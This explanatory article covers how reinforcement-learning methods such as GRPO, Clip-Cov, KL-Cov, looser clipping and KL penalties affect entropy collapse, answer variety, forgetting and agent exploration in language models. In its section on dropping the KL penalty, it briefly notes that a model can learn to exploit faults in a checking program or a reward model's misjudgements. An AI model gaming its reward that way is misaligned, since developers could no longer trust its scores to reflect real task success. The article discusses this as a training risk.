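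Version five added Clip-Cov, one of two methods Cui and colleagues proposed. It skips the update for a small fraction of the tokens that do most to lower entropy, 2 in every 10,000 in this run. Entropy rose and fell in shrinking swings, reached about 0.73, and was falling towards 0.64 at step 750. Verma first called 0.73 an equilibrium but later corrected this. Both values are far above the 0.188 at which the first version began, so the method did more than preserve the original entropy.

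This is a detailed account of one project, not a controlled comparison. Version five kept the looser limit from version four, so its result reflects the looser limit and Clip-Cov together. Verma recorded entropy at only some points in each run and filled in the curves between them, so the exact shape of the swings is uncertain. Clip-Cov worked less well in other runs. One agent improved early and then gave shorter and shorter responses. Some runs did well with low entropy, and a run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy up while its accuracy zigzagged.

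Verma suggests watching an agent's behaviour as well as its reward. In a later series of failed runs, the number of searches and other steps per question jumped about 15 training steps before the reward fell.

### Why a uniform bonus rewards nonsense

A language model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, of which only a few make sense at any point. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99 per cent. If it gives the remaining 1 per cent to a single sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.056. If it spreads that 1 per cent evenly over 100,000 nonsensical tokens, the entropy is 0.171. An entropy bonus therefore rewards the nonsense about three times as much. With a 1 per cent chance of nonsense at each token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten nonsensical ones, and the model would condition later tokens on them.

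Xu and colleagues found that, with a bonus, entropy surged after about 400 training steps and the answers became much longer. Despite the extra variety, the model solved fewer problems than one trained with plain GRPO on all four benchmarks tested, when given 32 attempts at each problem. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, it solved 33.6 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for plain GRPO.

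A more selective bonus can avoid the nonsense. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, measure entropy only among the most likely tokens and give more weight to points in an answer where the model is uncertain, especially where its top two choices are close. They also add a penalty that applies only if entropy at those points drops below a set fraction of its level early in training.

They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. When the model's most common answer from several attempts at each problem was counted, its average score across five mathematics benchmarks was 41.6 per cent, compared with 35.5 with GRPO and 38.7 with the best rival method, which adjusts the size of an ordinary entropy bonus during training. The average accuracy of single answers improved less, from 30.3 per cent with GRPO to 32.7, compared with 32.4 for the same rival. Three of the benchmarks have only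 30 problems each, so each problem counts for 3.3 points of that benchmark's score.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also found that uncertainty is concentrated at certain points, such as words that connect steps in an argument ("because", "however"). Its method gives extra credit to tokens chosen under high uncertainty, but caps it so that correctness still determines the direction of training.

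### Changing the updates instead of the reward

**Looser clipping** lets training raise a token's probability further on each batch of answers. GRPO normally stops pushing a token's probability once it has risen or fallen by 20 per cent relative to the model that wrote the batch. A token with a probability of 0.9 can reach certainty without hitting this limit, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale training, raised the upper limit to 28 per cent and kept the lower limit at 20. A useful token could then climb from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22.

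Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding errors in common training software made promising tokens hit the upper limit on probability growth too soon. The software stored some values with 16-bit precision, and on average the rounding made a token's probability seem to have grown more than it had. When the researchers corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise number format, entropy rose rapidly in a run with DAPO's limits, where it had previously collapsed. They conclude that some of the collapses reported earlier may have been caused by a numerical fault rather than by the training method.

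Because a fixed limit can overshoot, Petrenko and colleagues also tried an adjustable one. If entropy is below its starting level, their method raises the upper limit by 5 per cent of its current value, up to a maximum of 32 per cent. If entropy is above its starting level, the method lowers the limit in the same way, to a minimum of 20 per cent. A rule that only raised the limit could not counter an explosion in entropy.

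**Limits on the tokens that drive collapse** are based on the rule about likely and unlikely tokens. Cui and colleagues showed that entropy falls when the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its score is positive. Their Clip-Cov method skips updates for some of the tokens with the highest covariance. Their KL-Cov method still updates such tokens but penalises large changes in their probabilities.

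The results in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page of documentation for a training library, varied with the size of the model. KL-Cov raised the 32-billion-weight model's score on the 2024 AIME from 21.8 per cent with GRPO to 36.8, but raised the 7-billion-weight model's score only from 21.2 to 22.6. Looser clipping raised the larger model's score from the GRPO level to 35.6 per cent but lowered the smaller one's to 18.1.

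**Bonuses for rare answers** give more credit to success by an unlikely route. One of Petrenko and colleagues' methods changes a token's advantage from A to

A − ζ|A|L,

where L shows how likely the token was compared with the average choice at that point, on a logarithmic scale, and ζ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose ζ is 0.05 and L is −3 for a rare token. An advantage of 1 becomes 1.15, and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.85. The model gains more from a rare success and loses less from a rare failure. A nonsensical token that leads to a wrong answer still counts against it, which is a safeguard that a bonus for entropy alone lacks. The method doubles or halves ζ depending on whether entropy is below or above its starting level, and can reverse the adjustment if entropy stays too high.

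Xu and colleagues estimate how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then strengthen the updates that raise it and weaken those that lower it until the two totals match. For example, if the reductions add up to 3 and the increases to 1, the method halves the reductions and multiplies the increases by 1.5, so each total becomes 1.5.

They compared several methods on the same 7-billion-weight model:

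| Training method | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2 |
| GRPO | 45.5 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.8 |
| GRPO with looser clipping | 49.8 |
| GRPO with one update per batch | 50.1 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 |
| Balanced updates | 52.4 |

GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of answers, so the later updates rely on answers from a slightly outdated model. Making one update per batch added 4.6 points, even though entropy collapsed as before. Also balancing the updates added another 2.3 points. Most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO therefore came from using fresh answers rather than from preserving entropy. Xu and colleagues chose the best saved version of each model by its average score on these benchmarks, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

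Petrenko and colleagues reached a similar result on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps. Their methods beat comparable methods that reused answers, but their highest score came from a simpler method that used only fresh answers and did not explicitly control entropy. It completed 79 per cent of the normal test tasks and 71 per cent of the harder ones, the best results on the benchmark at the time. Explicit control may be most useful when developers reuse answers to save time.

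In the same experiments, models that kept more entropy throughout training scored higher, but a difference in entropy only in the last steps hardly affected the score. Becoming certain does harm mainly when it happens too early, as with the gambler whose machines never change.

### Which kind of variety to keep

Total entropy is a poor guide to how well training has gone. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion weights and found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it solved 71.0 per cent of mathematics problems at the first attempt, about the same as with GRPO (71.8 per cent). Wrong answers generally had higher entropy than correct ones, so a model's high entropy can come mainly from uncertainty in its wrong answers.

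The researchers then grouped correct answers by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which depends on how evenly the model spreads its answers among them. For the model with methods A and B, this number would fall from 1.57 to 1.14, so it would retain 73 per cent. The real models retained more, between 84 and almost 100 per cent. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems when they had 64 attempts, though this association rests on five or six models of each size, each trained once. The low-entropy method did worst on this test, solving 89.6 per cent of problems with the larger model. The untrained model solved 94.8 per cent, although it got only 36.0 per cent right at the first attempt.

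Clip-Cov, the method that stabilised Verma's agent, failed in one of these runs. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the larger model's accuracy fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent and did not recover. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and it almost stopped presenting a final answer in the required form. Nearly every answer failed, so the groups contained no successes to learn from. Clip-Cov limits a few tokens that reduce entropy, and this could not make the model finish its answers again.

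### Staying close to a reference model

Designers can also restrict how far a model moves from its reference model, usually a copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning began. Training then aims for the highest value of

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact solution. The probability of each answer is proportional to

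reference probability × e^(reward/β).

The designer divides these values by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. Any other policy could be improved by shifting some probability from one answer to another.

Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. The new probability of the correct answer is 0.1e^(1/β) / (0.1e^(1/β) + 0.9).

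| Strength of the penalty (β) | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 |

At β = 10, the penalty protects the model's earlier behaviour so strongly that the model learns almost nothing. Weaker penalties allow large changes, but rare answers are still hard to make common. If the reference model gave an answer with a probability of one in a million, training with β = 0.25 would raise that only to about 1 in 18,000, and an answer that the reference model could never give would stay impossible.

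The ideal policy also keeps equally good answers in their original proportion. For the model with methods A and B, a β of about 0.24 reduces wrong answers to 1 per cent and raises B's share from 10 to 16.5 per cent. Training without a penalty reduced B's share to 3 per cent. But actual training only approximates the ideal policy. Yang and colleagues include this penalty in their description of GRPO and still report that models trained with it lose variety.

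The same mathematics explains why an entropy bonus is hard to tune. It is equivalent to a penalty for leaving a reference model that picks every token with equal probability, so it pulls the model towards random text. A modest change in the bonus's weight can make a nearly certain choice unlikely. Suppose one token earns a reward of 1 and 100,000 others earn nothing. With a weight of 0.05, the ideal policy picks the good token more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but with a weight of 0.1, it does so only 18 per cent of the time.

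### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

*DAPO* removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so the penalty serves no purpose. Petrenko and colleagues also cite evidence that the penalty limits how much a model can learn.

The argument is strongest when a program can check the answers, because a correct number is correct however unusual the route to it, although even a checking program can have faults that a model learns to exploit. If the reward comes from a second model trained to imitate human preferences rather than a program, that model may misjudge unfamiliar text. Pan and colleagues note that training moves the language model further and further from the text the second model was trained on. A penalty for moving away from the reference model then protects against false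 rewards as well as the loss of old behaviour.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent version of the model in training. Without these replacements, the penalty would grow as the model improved, until it outweighed the reward and learning stalled.

Resetting the reference lets developers make a large change in several limited stages. In the example with a reference probability of 0.1 and β = 1, one stage raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.23. If that model becomes the new reference, and the reference is reset again after each stage, the next three stages raise it to 0.45, 0.69 and 0.86. Four stages at β = 1 end at the same point as one stage at β = 0.25. The developers can check the model between stages, but each reset weakens the protection, because the new reference may have lost something the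 original could do.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides evidence that staying close to the original model limits catastrophic forgetting. The researchers taught models new tasks either by reinforcement learning or by training them to imitate worked examples. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had caused less forgetting. Across methods, the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from the original, measured by KL divergence on the new task.

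Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original because it reinforces answers the model already gives. In the example with two methods, a model that always used A would have a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original, compared with 2.30 for one that always used B. Reinforcement learning would lead the model to A, whereas imitation would lead it to B if all the examples used B. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when they designed the examples to keep the model as close as possible to the original. Distance from the original therefore seems to matter more than the type of training. Their reinforcement learning used no explicit penalty for moving away from the original, so the study supports staying close but did not test whether a penalty is the best way to do it.

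A model can stay fairly close to the original and still lose its variety, as the model that always uses A does. Such a model may remember its old skills but struggle to learn new ones. Petrenko and colleagues trained some models on mathematics and then on AppWorld, and others in the reverse order. Averaged over three runs, models whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO did worse on the second task than models that had kept their entropy. A penalty for moving away from the reference model may protect what a model knows, but developers who plan further training also have a reason to preserve its entropy.

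### Exploration in use

Variety in a model's wording is different from exploration by an agent that uses the model. An agent may phrase its plans in many ways and still keep pressing the same button. It may also test each button in turn while choosing every word with near certainty.

Early studies found that language-model agents explored too little. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied and colleagues reported that models playing bandit games settled too soon on whichever option had done best so far. They often failed to act on a better strategy that they could describe. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning made them explore more. Trying other options in a bandit game can lead to higher rewards, so training can reinforce exploration. However, the same kind of training can reduce the variety of a model's answers to mathematics problems.

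Those findings are now out of date. A more recent test, ARC-AGI-3, puts agents in unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The same model scored nearly 30 points higher with the adapted setup, so an agent's success at exploring depends on the system around the model as well as the model's training.
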